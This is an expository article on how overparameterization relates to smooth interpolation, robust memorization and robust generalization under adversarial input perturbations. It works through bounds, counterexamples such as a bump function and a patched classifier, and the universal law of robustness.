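# Robust Interpolation and Robust Generalization in Overparameterized Models

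## Background: fitting data, counting parameters and small input changes

A machine-learning model interpolates robustly if it fits its training data and still fits them when the training inputs change slightly. It generalizes robustly if its predictions also stay accurate under small changes to inputs outside the training data. Many models interpolate robustly but fail near new inputs. Theoretical results on how the number of adjustable parameters affects each property can look contradictory. Some theorems show that a smooth fit requires a very large model, while others show that extra parameters, or an exact fit to the training labels, can raise the worst-case loss on new inputs.

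### Fitting data and counting parameters

Supervised learning starts from $n$ examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$. Each input $x_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers and each $y_i$ is a label. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, $n$ is 60,000, $d$ is 784 (one brightness value per pixel) and the label is the digit. A model is a function $f_w$ with $p$ adjustable numbers $w$, its parameters; in a neural network these are mostly the weights on the connections. Training searches for parameter values that make the loss, a measure of error, small on the $n$ examples. The goal is a low loss on new inputs, which are usually assumed to come from the same unknown distribution as the examples.

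A model interpolates when it fits the training labels exactly or nearly exactly. An exact fit means solving $n$ equations, $f_w(x_i)=y_i$. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) starts from the classical rule that solving $n$ equations generically requires only $n$ unknowns, so about $n$ parameters should be enough. A classifier with $K$ classes usually has $K$ outputs and so $nK$ equations, and small networks on MNIST do begin to fit perfectly at around $nK$ parameters. An overparameterized model has more parameters than examples, $p>n$, and many modern networks have far more.

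Labels are often noisy: an annotator slips, or the input does not settle the answer. The noise level is the variance that remains in the label once the input is known, averaged over inputs, $\sigma^2=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)]$. It puts a floor under the expected squared loss, because every predictor $f$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,(f(x)-y)^2=\sigma^2+\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x)-\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]\big)^2 .$$

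Suppose the correct label is $+1$ or $-1$, and each label has a 10% chance of being recorded with the wrong sign. Given the input, the recorded label has mean $\pm 0.8$ and variance $1-0.64=0.36$, so no predictor can have an expected squared error below 0.36 on new data. A model that reproduces all the recorded labels still has a training loss of zero. For classification error, the floor is 10%. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) conclude in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that no bound on the gap between an interpolating model's training error and its true error can be smaller than the noise level, however much data there is. A training loss clearly below the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is thus a sign that the model has fitted noise. With noisy labels, "interpolation" includes any such fit, even if it is not exact.

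Large models often fit noise in their training data and still predict well, although textbooks present fitting noise as the standard way to predict badly. Overfitting is called benign when a model fits noisy labels exactly and still comes close to the lowest possible loss on new, unperturbed inputs. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for the linear model that fits the data exactly with the smallest parameter vector. Essentially, the data must have many more than $n$ directions of small variance, which matter little for prediction and in which the label noise can be absorbed. In a related pattern, double descent, clean test loss first falls as the model grows, then climbs to a peak where the model is just large enough to fit the training data, then falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern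 machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, fitted 10,000 MNIST images with weighted sums of random features. The classifier with 10,000 features fitted the training images perfectly but was useless on new ones, while classifiers with many more features beat the best of the small models. Their explanation is that a larger class of functions contains smoother exact fits, which training can then find. These results do not show that interpolation is safe in general. Almost all the results on neural networks assume a dimension well above the number of examples, as *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) still describes a complete theory of double descent as elusive.

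### Small changes to the input

A model can do well on new inputs but fail when someone alters those inputs very slightly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They changed every pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, in a photograph that the image network GoogLeNet had classified correctly. A person sees no difference, but the network's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the caption in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example, and the alteration is called an adversarial perturbation.

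Suppose a linear score $w\cdot x$ has 3,072 input coordinates and weights that average 0.1 in absolute value. Moving each coordinate by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $0.007\times 0.1\times 3072\approx 2.15$, although no single coordinate moves noticeably. If the directions were random, the contributions would mostly cancel, so ordinary noise does much less damage than a deliberate change of the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable to the same kind of change. Their fast gradient sign method moves each coordinate by a fixed amount in whichever direction increases the loss, and it needs only one gradient computation.

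The size of an input change $\delta$ depends on the norm used to measure it. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any coordinate, $\max_j|\delta_j|$, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, $(\sum_j\delta_j^2)^{1/2}$. The perturbation radius $r$ is the largest change, in the chosen norm, that the adversary may make. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with $d=3072$ coordinates, the usual benchmark radii are 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A change of 8/255 in every coordinate has Euclidean length $(8/255)\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74$, more than three times the $\ell_2$ radius. A theorem about Euclidean distance therefore does not apply to an $\ell_\infty$ experiment without conversion, which can greatly weaken the result in high dimension.

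The weakness seen in 2014 persists in recent models. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, changed pixels by at most 4/255 and, in 38% of their image pairs, made a current vision-language model name a different object and deny the real one. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to small norm-bounded changes a "toy" problem that the field has still largely failed to solve.

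### Clean loss and robust loss

The ball $B_r(x)$ is the set of points within distance $r$ of $x$. The clean loss is the model's loss at $x$, and the robust loss is its largest loss over $B_r(x)$. Each can be an average over the $n$ training examples or an expectation over new data, which gives four quantities. The table gives all four for squared loss and, with labels $\pm1$, for classification error. The squared-loss definitions follow *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026), and the robust classification definitions follow *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022).

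| | Squared loss | Classification error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training loss | $\frac1n\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$ | share of $i$ with $\operatorname{sgn} f(x_i)\neq y_i$ |
| Clean test loss | $\mathbb{E}\,(f(x)-y)^2$ | $\Pr[\operatorname{sgn} f(x)\neq y]$ |
| Robust training loss | $\frac1n\sum_i \max_{x'\in B_r(x_i)}(f(x')-y_i)^2$ | share of $i$ with $\operatorname{sgn} f(x')\neq y_i$ for some $x'\in B_r(x_i)$ |
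| Robust test loss | $\mathbb{E}\,\max_{x'\in B_r(x)}(f(x')-y)^2$ | $\Pr[\operatorname{sgn} f(x')\neq y \text{ for some } x'\in B_r(x)]$ |

The label stays fixed while the input moves, which makes sense only if $r$ is too small to change the input's true class, for example from cat to dog. At $r=0$ the robust losses reduce to the clean ones.

The two columns can differ. Suppose a model outputs exactly 1 at a training point with label $+1$, so its clean loss there is zero, and its output falls by 10 per unit of distance in some direction. With $r=0.05$, the adversary can lower the output to 0.5. The robust squared loss at that point is then 0.25, but the robust classification error is zero because the sign is still right. If the output falls by 30 per unit instead, the adversary can lower it to $-0.5$, which makes the robust squared loss 2.25 and the classification wrong.

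What matters in this example is steepness, and the standard measure of it is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input:

$$L=\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}.$$

Moving the input a distance $r$ changes the output by at most $Lr$. The supremum defining $L$ covers the whole input space, including regions with no data, so a single steep spot anywhere makes $L$ large. An average gradient would be a poor substitute for $L$, because a function can be almost flat nearly everywhere and still be very steep close to the training points. Bubeck and Sellke note that such a function can interpolate the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small.

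The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which minimizes the robust training loss in place of the clean one:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{x'\in B_r(x_i)}\ \ell\big(f_w(x'),y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss at a single example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method this form. For the inner maximum they start at a random point in the ball around a training input, take a small step that increases the loss, project back into the ball if the step has left it, and repeat. For the outer minimum they adjust the parameters by gradient descent, using the altered inputs as if they were the data. The search for the maximum can miss. A reported robust loss is therefore only a lower bound on the true one, although Mądry and colleagues found that 100,000 random restarts around the same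 image led to very similar loss values.

Adversarial training helps a good deal. In Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST experiments with the one-step attack, it reduced a network's error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more. Progress on harder images has been slower. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 CIFAR-10 models at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. The most robust model classifies 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly and 75.28% under attack.

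Mądry and colleagues state their objective as an expectation over the data distribution, and a low value of that expectation would protect new inputs. But a training algorithm has only the $n$ examples, so it minimizes the average in the formula above. A low average shows that the model is robust around those examples, but it may show nothing about the rest of the distribution.

### Two questions about model size

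One question is how the number of parameters affects a robust fit to the training points. A robust fit can mean smooth interpolation, which is fitting the labels with a small Lipschitz constant, or robust memorization, which is giving the right label throughout the ball of radius $r$ around every training input. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness concerns smooth interpolation. In the version given in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026), fitting below the noise level with a bounded Lipschitz constant requires on the order of $nd$ parameters, while fitting without that bound requires about $n$.

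The other question is how the number of parameters affects the robust test loss, the worst-case loss around new inputs. A model generalizes robustly when this loss is low. The robust generalization gap is the robust test loss minus the robust training loss. Li and colleagues observe that adversarial training can bring robust training accuracy on CIFAR-10 to nearly 100%, but every existing method leaves a large robust test error. The robust test loss can also rise while the robust training loss is still falling, which researchers call robust overfitting.

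Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, but acknowledged a mismatch. The law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, while the experiments measure robust accuracy on test images. They called the relationship between training error, Lipschitz constant and robust generalization error "a fantastic open problem". To make the comparison, they took the view, without proof, that a small robust generalization error should imply both a small training error and a small Lipschitz constant.

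## Smooth fit, robust fit on the training points, low robust loss on new inputs: which implies which

A theorem about "robust interpolation" may concern smooth interpolation or robust memorization, neither of which is robust generalization. In one paper, Bubeck and Sellke use the phrase for smooth interpolation in their own result and for robust memorization when discussing earlier work. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) uses it in the smooth, or Lipschitz, sense. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (2024) notes that applications usually call for robust generalization, but its theorem covers only robust interpolation and leaves the extension to generalization open.

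### Smooth interpolation and robust memorization

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, define robust memorization relative to the distance between classes. Let $\epsilon$ be half the smallest distance between two training inputs with different labels. A function $f$ robustly memorizes the data at robustness ratio $\rho$ if $f(x')=y_i$ for every $x'$ within distance $r=\rho\epsilon$ of $x_i$. Robust memorization at ratio 0 is ordinary interpolation. Above 1, balls around some differently labeled points overlap, so $f$ would have to take two values at the same point. At exactly 1 the balls touch, which rules out every continuous function. Only the ratio matters, because if all distances double, the same network with its first-layer weights halved memorizes the stretched data at the same ratio.

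On the standard image benchmarks the ratio is comfortably below 1. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched the training sets for the closest pair of images with different labels. In CIFAR-10 that pair is 0.212 apart in $\ell_\infty$, so $\epsilon=0.106$, and the usual radius of 0.031 gives a ratio of about 0.29. For MNIST at radius 0.1 the ratio is about 0.27. For SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it is about 0.66, once three duplicate or very noisy images are out of the way. (Kim and colleagues work mainly with Euclidean distance, but the ratio has the same meaning in any norm.)

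Smooth interpolation implies robust memorization at small radii if a prediction counts as correct when its sign matches the label. Suppose the labels are $\pm1$, $f(x_i)=y_i$, and $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz. Within distance $r$ of $x_i$, the output changes by at most $Lr$, so it cannot change sign if $Lr<1$. Yang and colleagues prove a version that requires the slope to be small only within distance $r$ of $x_i$.

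The converse fails, since robust memorization does not constrain the function outside the training balls, where it can be as steep as one likes. Under the exact definition of Kim and colleagues, a high robustness ratio even forces steepness. Take two points with labels $+1$ and $-1$ at distance $2\epsilon$. The gap between their balls is $2\epsilon(1-\rho)$ wide, and the output has to fall by 2 across it, so

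$$L\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\epsilon(1-\rho)} .$$

At $\rho=0.9$ this is ten times the slope needed to fit the two points alone. A function that is constant on larger balls is more robust in the memorization sense but less smooth.

### What a small Lipschitz constant guarantees

For squared loss, the clean loss, the Lipschitz constant and the radius together bound the robust loss. More and colleagues prove the bound on the training set:

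$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{x'\in B_r(x_i)}(f(x')-y_i)^2\ \le\ \Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2}+Lr\Big)^2 .$$

To prove this, let $e_i=|f(x_i)-y_i|$ be the error at $x_i$. The error anywhere in the ball is at most $e_i+Lr$, by the triangle inequality and the definition of $L$. Squaring this bound and averaging gives the mean of $e_i^2$, plus $2Lr$ times the mean of $e_i$, plus $L^2r^2$. The mean of $e_i$ is at most the square root of the mean of $e_i^2$ by Cauchy–Schwarz, and substituting this gives the square on the right.

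Nothing in this argument depends on the $x_i$ being training points. With expectations over new data in place of averages, it gives

$$\text{robust test loss}\ \le\ \big(\sqrt{\text{clean test loss}}+Lr\big)^2 .$$

A function with clean test loss 0.01 and $L=2$ therefore has a robust test loss of at most $(0.1+0.2)^2=0.09$ at $r=0.1$. For classification, if the adversary can flip the sign of the output at a new input, the output already differed from the label by at least $1-Lr$ before the attack. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the clean test loss divided by $(1-Lr)^2$, which here is $0.01/0.64$, or about 1.6%.

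So a smooth function that predicts well on new inputs is also robust on new inputs. Read backwards, the inequality shows that an accurate but fragile function must be steep:

$$L\ \ge\ \frac{\sqrt{\text{robust test loss}}-\sqrt{\text{clean test loss}}}{r}.$$

With a clean test loss of 0.01 and a robust test loss of 1 at $r=0.1$, $L$ is at least 9.

The guarantee requires a low clean *test* loss, but interpolation ensures only a low clean *training* loss. When labels are noisy, no predictor has a test loss below the noise level $\sigma^2$, so More and colleagues conclude that the robust generalization gap is at least $\sigma^2-(\sqrt{\text{clean training loss}}+Lr)^2$. In the earlier example of labels with a 10% chance of a wrong sign, $\sigma^2$ was 0.36. A function that fits them exactly with $Lr=0.2$ has a robust training loss of at most 0.04 and a robust test loss of at least 0.36. A smoother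 exact fit has a larger guaranteed gap, because smoothness lowers the bound on the robust training loss but not the minimum test loss set by the noise.

Without noise, the argument for a gap no longer applies, since the true labels might allow zero loss everywhere. Even then, a smooth exact fit is not guaranteed to generalize.

### A smooth fit that fails on new inputs

Take $n$ training points on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, all at least distance 1 from each other. This is the usual situation in high dimension: two random directions are nearly perpendicular, which puts the points about $\sqrt2$ apart. Bubeck and Sellke note that for $n$ up to any fixed power of $d$, random points are all at least 1 apart except with a probability exponentially small in $d$. They then fit arbitrary labels by placing a bump on each point. With labels $\pm1$ and cone-shaped bumps of radius 1/2, the function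 is

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\max\big(0,\ 1-2\lVert x-x_i\rVert\big).$$

The bumps do not overlap, so at most one term is nonzero at any input, the slope never exceeds 2, and $L=2$. The output equals the label at each training point, so the clean training loss is 0. At $r=0.1$ the adversary can lower the output from 1 to 0.8, which makes the robust training loss $0.2^2=0.04$, equal to the inequality's bound. The sign stays correct for any radius below 1/2. This function is both a smooth interpolation and a robust memorization, and it needs only about $nd$ parameters.

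On new inputs, the model does no better than one that always outputs 0. A new random point is also about $\sqrt2$ from every training point, so no bump reaches it or anything within 0.1 of it. The output there is 0 whatever the label is, and both the clean and the robust test loss are 1. With 60,000 training points in 784 dimensions, the size of MNIST, the chance that a new point comes within 0.6 of any training point is below $10^{-90}$.

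The bump function fails just as badly when the labels follow an easily learned rule as when they are arbitrary. Suppose the first coordinate is $+0.5$ for label $+1$ and $-0.5$ for label $-1$, and the other coordinates point in a random direction, scaled to keep each input on the unit sphere. The training points are still at least 1 apart with overwhelming probability, so the bump function fits them as before. The linear function $2x_1$ fits them too, with the same $L=2$, clean training loss of 0 and robust training loss of 0.04. Its robust test loss is 0.04, while the bump function's is 1. Any bound that depends only on the training losses and the Lipschitz constant has the same value for both functions.

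Something similar happens with networks trained on photographs. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained networks in which every layer is built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. If such a network's score for the right class exceeds every other score by more than $\sqrt2\,r$, its answer is certified at radius $r$, meaning that no Euclidean perturbation of size $r$ can change it. A fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation was certified on almost all training images, even at $r=1$. Its certified accuracy on test images was much lower at every radius. The failure is partial because these networks, unlike the bump function, do learn something about new inputs. The amount of data also mattered a good deal, as doubling the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified robust accuracy on test images by about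 five percentage points.

More data helps because it tends to put training points closer to new inputs. In the noiseless case, if a new input is within $\delta$ of a training point with the same label, an exact fit is off by at most $L(\delta+r)$ anywhere in the new input's ball. For the bump function at $r=0.1$, this keeps the sign right whenever $\delta<0.4$, but on a high-dimensional sphere $\delta$ is normally above 1.

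### An accurate classifier with patches on its training points

The bump function fails on unaltered new inputs as well, so anyone who looked at its clean test loss would reject it. A better disguise is a classifier that has low clean test error, fits every training ball, and is still fragile elsewhere. By the inequality such a classifier cannot be smooth. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, construct one under two main assumptions: the classes are more than $2r$ apart, and some classifier $f_{\text{clean}}$ is accurate on unaltered inputs but easy to attack. They patch it at the training points:

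$$f_S(x)=\begin{cases}\ y_i & \text{if } x \text{ lies within } r \text{ of a training point } x_i,\\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The classes are more than $2r$ apart, so balls around points of different classes cannot overlap and the definition is consistent. The robust training error is zero. The clean test error is no higher than that of $f_{\text{clean}}$, because any new input inside a training ball must share that ball's label. But around a new input far from all the training points, the classifier is still $f_{\text{clean}}$, so attacks succeed as often as before. The patches add only a moderate number of parameters.

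A construction by Prach and Lampert gives a concrete $f_{\text{clean}}$. Each input has $d-1$ coordinates equal to $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and an arbitrary rule $\phi$ assigns a label to each of the $2^{d-1}$ combinations. The last coordinate is a tiny number $\delta$ times the label. Reading the sign of that coordinate gives perfect accuracy, but perturbations slightly larger than $\delta$ can make every prediction wrong. A classifier that ignores the last coordinate, rounds the others to $\pm1$ and applies $\phi$ is perfectly robust.

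With $n=60{,}000$ examples, their recipe sets $d=23$, which gives about 4.2 million combinations, and the training set contains at most 1.4% of them. Patching the last-coordinate classifier at the training points, with any $r$ between $\delta$ and 1, gives zero clean test error, zero robust training error and a robust test error above 98%. Other learning methods could do better, but not by enough to be useful. The rule $\phi$ is arbitrary, so its values at the combinations in the training set carry no information about the rest, and Prach and Lampert prove that every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51% when averaged over all possible rules.

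Real images contain tiny features that predict the label, although they do not follow an arbitrary rule. In CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions along which the images vary most. The remainder carried about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on it reached about 85% test accuracy. They then built a data set from the 16 directions of largest variance together with everything after the 512th. An ordinary network reached 86% on it, while robust training reached only 35% robust test accuracy. An accurate and fragile $f_{\text{clean}}$ is therefore a realistic assumption. Whether adversarial training produces something like $f_S$ is a separate question.

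### How little the training balls cover

The patched classifier escapes notice because training balls occupy very little space in even moderately high dimension. Consider data spread evenly over a unit ball in 10 dimensions. A ball of radius 0.1 has $0.1^{10}=10^{-10}$ of its volume, so 60,000 of them cover at most

$$60{,}000\times10^{-10}=6\times10^{-6},$$

or 6 parts in a million. A patch can interfere with an attack on a new input only if the input lies within 0.2 of a training point, since otherwise its own ball does not meet any training ball. That is the case for at most $60{,}000\times0.2^{10}$, or about 0.6%, of new inputs. Patching therefore lowers the robust test error of $f_{\text{clean}}$ by at most 0.6 percentage points, while it brings the robust training error to zero.

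Ten dimensions is reasonable for simple images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated from distances between neighboring images that the data have only 7 to 13 degrees of freedom. Their estimates are 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbors are used. In 26 dimensions, the same 60,000 balls would cover at most $6\times10^{-22}$ of the unit ball. Real images cluster, so new ones tend to lie closer to training images than evenly spread data would, but the correction for this would have to be enormous to change the conclusion.

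An adversary also has no reason to keep the altered input among realistic images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, model the data as a $k$-dimensional surface $M$ inside the $d$-dimensional input space. A robust classifier has to be right throughout the tube of all points within $r$ of $M$, and that tube has the full dimension $d$. They bound the share of it that the training balls cover:

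$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(\text{training balls})}{\mathrm{vol}(\text{tube})}\ \le\ \frac{\pi^{k/2}\,\Gamma\!\big(\tfrac{d-k}{2}+1\big)}{\Gamma\!\big(\tfrac d2+1\big)}\cdot\frac{n\,r^k}{\mathrm{vol}_k(M)} ,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. Put the 10-dimensional unit ball into a space of 784 dimensions and the bound drops from $6\times10^{-6}$ to about $8\times10^{-17}$.

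These volumes measure how much of the neighborhood a perfect robust fit guarantees. A trained network may get more of it right, since it can extend the right label well beyond the balls. In an experiment from *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019), the data lie on two parallel flat squares at distance 2, with training points on a regular grid and test points at the centers of the grid cells. As the number of extra dimensions around the squares goes from 10 to 500, the bound on the covered share at $r=1$ falls from roughly a quarter to under 1%. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network, averaged over attack sizes, also fell, as the geometry predicts, but only from 94% to 87%.

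### When enough data closes the gap

Let $2R$ be the smallest distance between two classes, and suppose a classifier is correct within distance $R$ of every training point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that if every possible input is within $R-r$ of a training point, the classifier is robust at the smaller radius $r$ on all new inputs. By the triangle inequality, changing an input by at most $r$ keeps it within $R$ of that training point, where the classifier is correct. The argument works only if $R>r$. If the balls around the training points have the same radius $r$ as the attack, they must cover the tube of all points within $r$ of a possible input. Each ball reaches the edge of this tube only directly above its center, so no finite training set covers the whole tube.

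The required number of training points grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. If a class fills the 10-dimensional unit ball, with $R=0.2$ and $r=0.1$, every input must be within $R-r=0.1$ of a training point. That takes at least $10^{10}$ points, about 170,000 times the size of MNIST. Nearest-neighbor classification, which copies the label of the closest training point, allows a distance of $2(R-r)=0.2$, because its decision boundary lies halfway between the classes instead of where the training balls end. This lowers the minimum to $5^{10}$, or about 10 million.

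Prach and Lampert prove a comparable guarantee for random samples. If the inputs lie in the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ and some classifier is perfectly robust at $\ell_\infty$ radius $\delta$, then $37\lceil1/\delta\rceil^d$ examples are enough for nearest-neighbor classification to reach an average robust accuracy of 99% at radius $\delta/2$. For $\delta=0.1$ and $d=10$, that is 370 billion examples.

A formula from Yang and colleagues shows what the missing data would provide. Given two classes at least $2r$ apart, they set

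$$f(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,\text{negative class})-\mathrm{dist}(x,\text{positive class})}{2r}$$

and prove that $f$ has slope at most $1/r$ around the data and that its sign is right throughout the ball of radius $r$ around every possible input. The distances here run to the complete classes, including all the inputs nobody has collected. If distances to the training points of each class take their place, $f$ is just as smooth and just as robust at the training points, but elsewhere its sign is only the nearest neighbor's label. Yang and colleagues are right that separation makes robustness and accuracy compatible. It does not follow that 60,000 examples are enough to find the function that has both.

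All of this assumes correct labels. With noisy labels, a very dense sample has conflicting labels close together, and fitting them all requires a steep function. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* shows that smooth interpolation becomes impossible once $n$ grows faster than exponentially in $d$. Extra data can then help a learner that averages over neighboring labels, but not one that fits every label.

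### Robust predictions without interpolation

The converse also fails, since a function can have the lowest possible robust loss on new inputs without interpolating at all. With the same 10% of wrong signs on two well-separated classes, the best predictor outputs $0.8$ on one class and $-0.8$ on the other, and its clean test loss equals the noise level, 0.36. If it stays constant within $r$ of each class, the adversary cannot change its output, so its robust test loss is also 0.36, which is the lowest possible for any function.

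On the training set, this predictor is off by 0.2 on a correct label and by 1.8 on a flipped one. The average squared error is $0.9\times0.04+0.1\times3.24=0.36$, give or take about 0.004 for 60,000 examples. The predictor has not fitted the noise, so it does not interpolate, and the lower bounds on the size of interpolating models do not apply to it. Bubeck and Sellke remark that stopping training once the loss reaches the noise level could avoid the need for a very large model.

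A low robust test loss does not imply a small Lipschitz constant either. Adding the ripple $0.01\sin(10^6x_1)$ to a smooth function with zero robust test loss changes each output by at most 0.01. The robust test loss is then at most 0.0001, but the Lipschitz constant is around 10,000. Bubeck and Sellke's working assumption is that a small robust generalization error should come with a small training error and a small Lipschitz constant. This may be reasonable for the networks people actually train, but in general a small robust generalization error does not guarantee a small Lipschitz constant. With noisy labels, it also does not guarantee the fit below the noise level that their theorem requires.

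### The implications in one table

Here labels are $\pm1$, and "small $L$" means that $Lr$ is well below 1. Under label noise, a "low loss" is one close to the noise level.

| Property of the function | Does it imply this? | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth interpolation | Robust memorization at radius $r$ | Yes, if $Lr<1$ | The output cannot change sign within the ball |
| Robust memorization | Smooth interpolation | No | The function can be steep outside the training balls |
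| Smooth interpolation | Low robust test loss | No | Bump function |
| Robust memorization and low clean test error | Low robust test error | No | Patched classifier of Li and Li |
| Low clean test loss and small $L$ | Low robust test loss | Yes | Robust test loss is at most $(\sqrt{\text{clean test loss}}+Lr)^2$ |
| Right label within $R$ of every training point, and a training point within $R-r$ of every input | Zero robust test error at radius $r$ (correct labels) | Yes | The training balls cover every altered input |
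| Low robust test loss | Low clean test loss | Yes | The unaltered input is one of the adversary's options |
| Low robust test loss | Small $L$ | No | A fine ripple raises $L$ but barely changes the loss |
| Low robust test loss | Interpolation | No, with noisy labels | The best predictor does not fit the noise |

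## How many parameters a smooth fit needs

The bump function fits arbitrary labels smoothly, but it has about $nd$ parameters, while an ordinary fit needs only about $n$. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, for a very wide range of model classes, fitting noisy labels this smoothly requires at least $nd$ parameters, up to constant and logarithmic factors. They call this result the universal law of robustness.

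### The law of robustness

Let $\varepsilon$ now be the amount by which a model's training loss falls below the noise level $\sigma^2$. The labels lie between $-1$ and $1$, and the inputs have length about 1. With high probability over the choice of training data, every function $f$ in a class with $p$ parameters satisfies

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (f(x_i)-y_i)^2\le\sigma^2-\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

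where $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Because the statement covers every function in the class, it does not matter which training algorithm found the fit.

For an exact fit $\varepsilon=\sigma^2$, so the factor $\varepsilon/\sigma$ is simply $\sigma$. It equals 1 if the labels are coin flips between $+1$ and $-1$, and 0.6 if 10% of otherwise predictable labels have the wrong sign. A fit that removes only half of the noise in the second case has a factor of 0.3. Solving for the number of parameters gives

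$$p\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{nd}{L^2}.$$

If a model with 10,000 parameters exactly fits 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions with coin-flip labels, its Lipschitz constant $L$ must be of order $\sqrt{10^6/10^4}=10$. Reducing $L$ to order 1 takes about a million parameters. Halving $L$ always takes four times as many parameters.

These figures show how $L$ scales with $p$, but its actual values also depend on the constants. In the version Peter proves with explicit constants, the lower bound includes a factor of 1/512. His theorem also requires $n\varepsilon^2\ge4096\log(16/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. Neither $\varepsilon$ nor $\delta$ can exceed 1, so $n$ must be above 11,000, and the theorem does not apply to 10,000 examples. Peter did not try to optimize the constants.

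### What the law assumes

The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every smooth function is nearly constant over most of them. Precisely, there is a constant $c$ such that every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ satisfies, for all $t\ge0$,

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f(x)|\ge t\,\big]\ \le\ 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big).$$

The output of $f$ therefore typically varies by only about $L/\sqrt d$, even if its full range is much wider. For example, on the unit sphere in 100 dimensions, $f(x)=x_1$ ranges from $-1$ to $1$. But the squared coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 0.1 in size, and values near 1 are extremely rare. Uniform distributions on spheres and cubes satisfy isoperimetry when suitably scaled, as do Gaussian distributions with variance $1/d$ per coordinate. The law also covers mixtures of such distributions, such as one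 per class, as long as there are far fewer components than training examples.

Without isoperimetry, $d$ can be the wrong number to put in the formula. Suppose we append 900 zeros to each 100-dimensional input. The formula with $d=1000$ now gives ten million parameters, but a million still suffice, because the bump function does not have to depend on the added coordinates. The inequality above fails because $x_1$ still varies by about 0.1, when with $d=1000$ and the old $c$ it should vary by only about 0.03. Restoring the inequality requires a $c$ ten times larger, which cancels the tenfold increase in $d$ because the lower bound on $L$ is proportional to $\sqrt{d/c}$. Photographs have this problem to some extent, since neighboring pixels are far from independent. Bubeck and Sellke show that for data on certain curved surfaces the law holds with the dimension of the surface as $d$, and they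 hope that a similar effective dimension works for images.

The law requires a positive noise level because, without noise, a small smooth model might fit perfectly. In the earlier example where the first coordinate is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$ according to the label, the function $2x_1$ fits any number of examples with $L=2$ and a single parameter. Once 10% of the labels have the wrong sign, its training loss is about $0.1\times 2^2=0.4$. This is above the noise level of 0.36, so the function no longer counts as a fit and the law does not apply to it. Bubeck and Sellke believe that versions of the law may hold without noise. Such a version would have to consider which functions training finds, because a small smooth function that fits the data may well exist.

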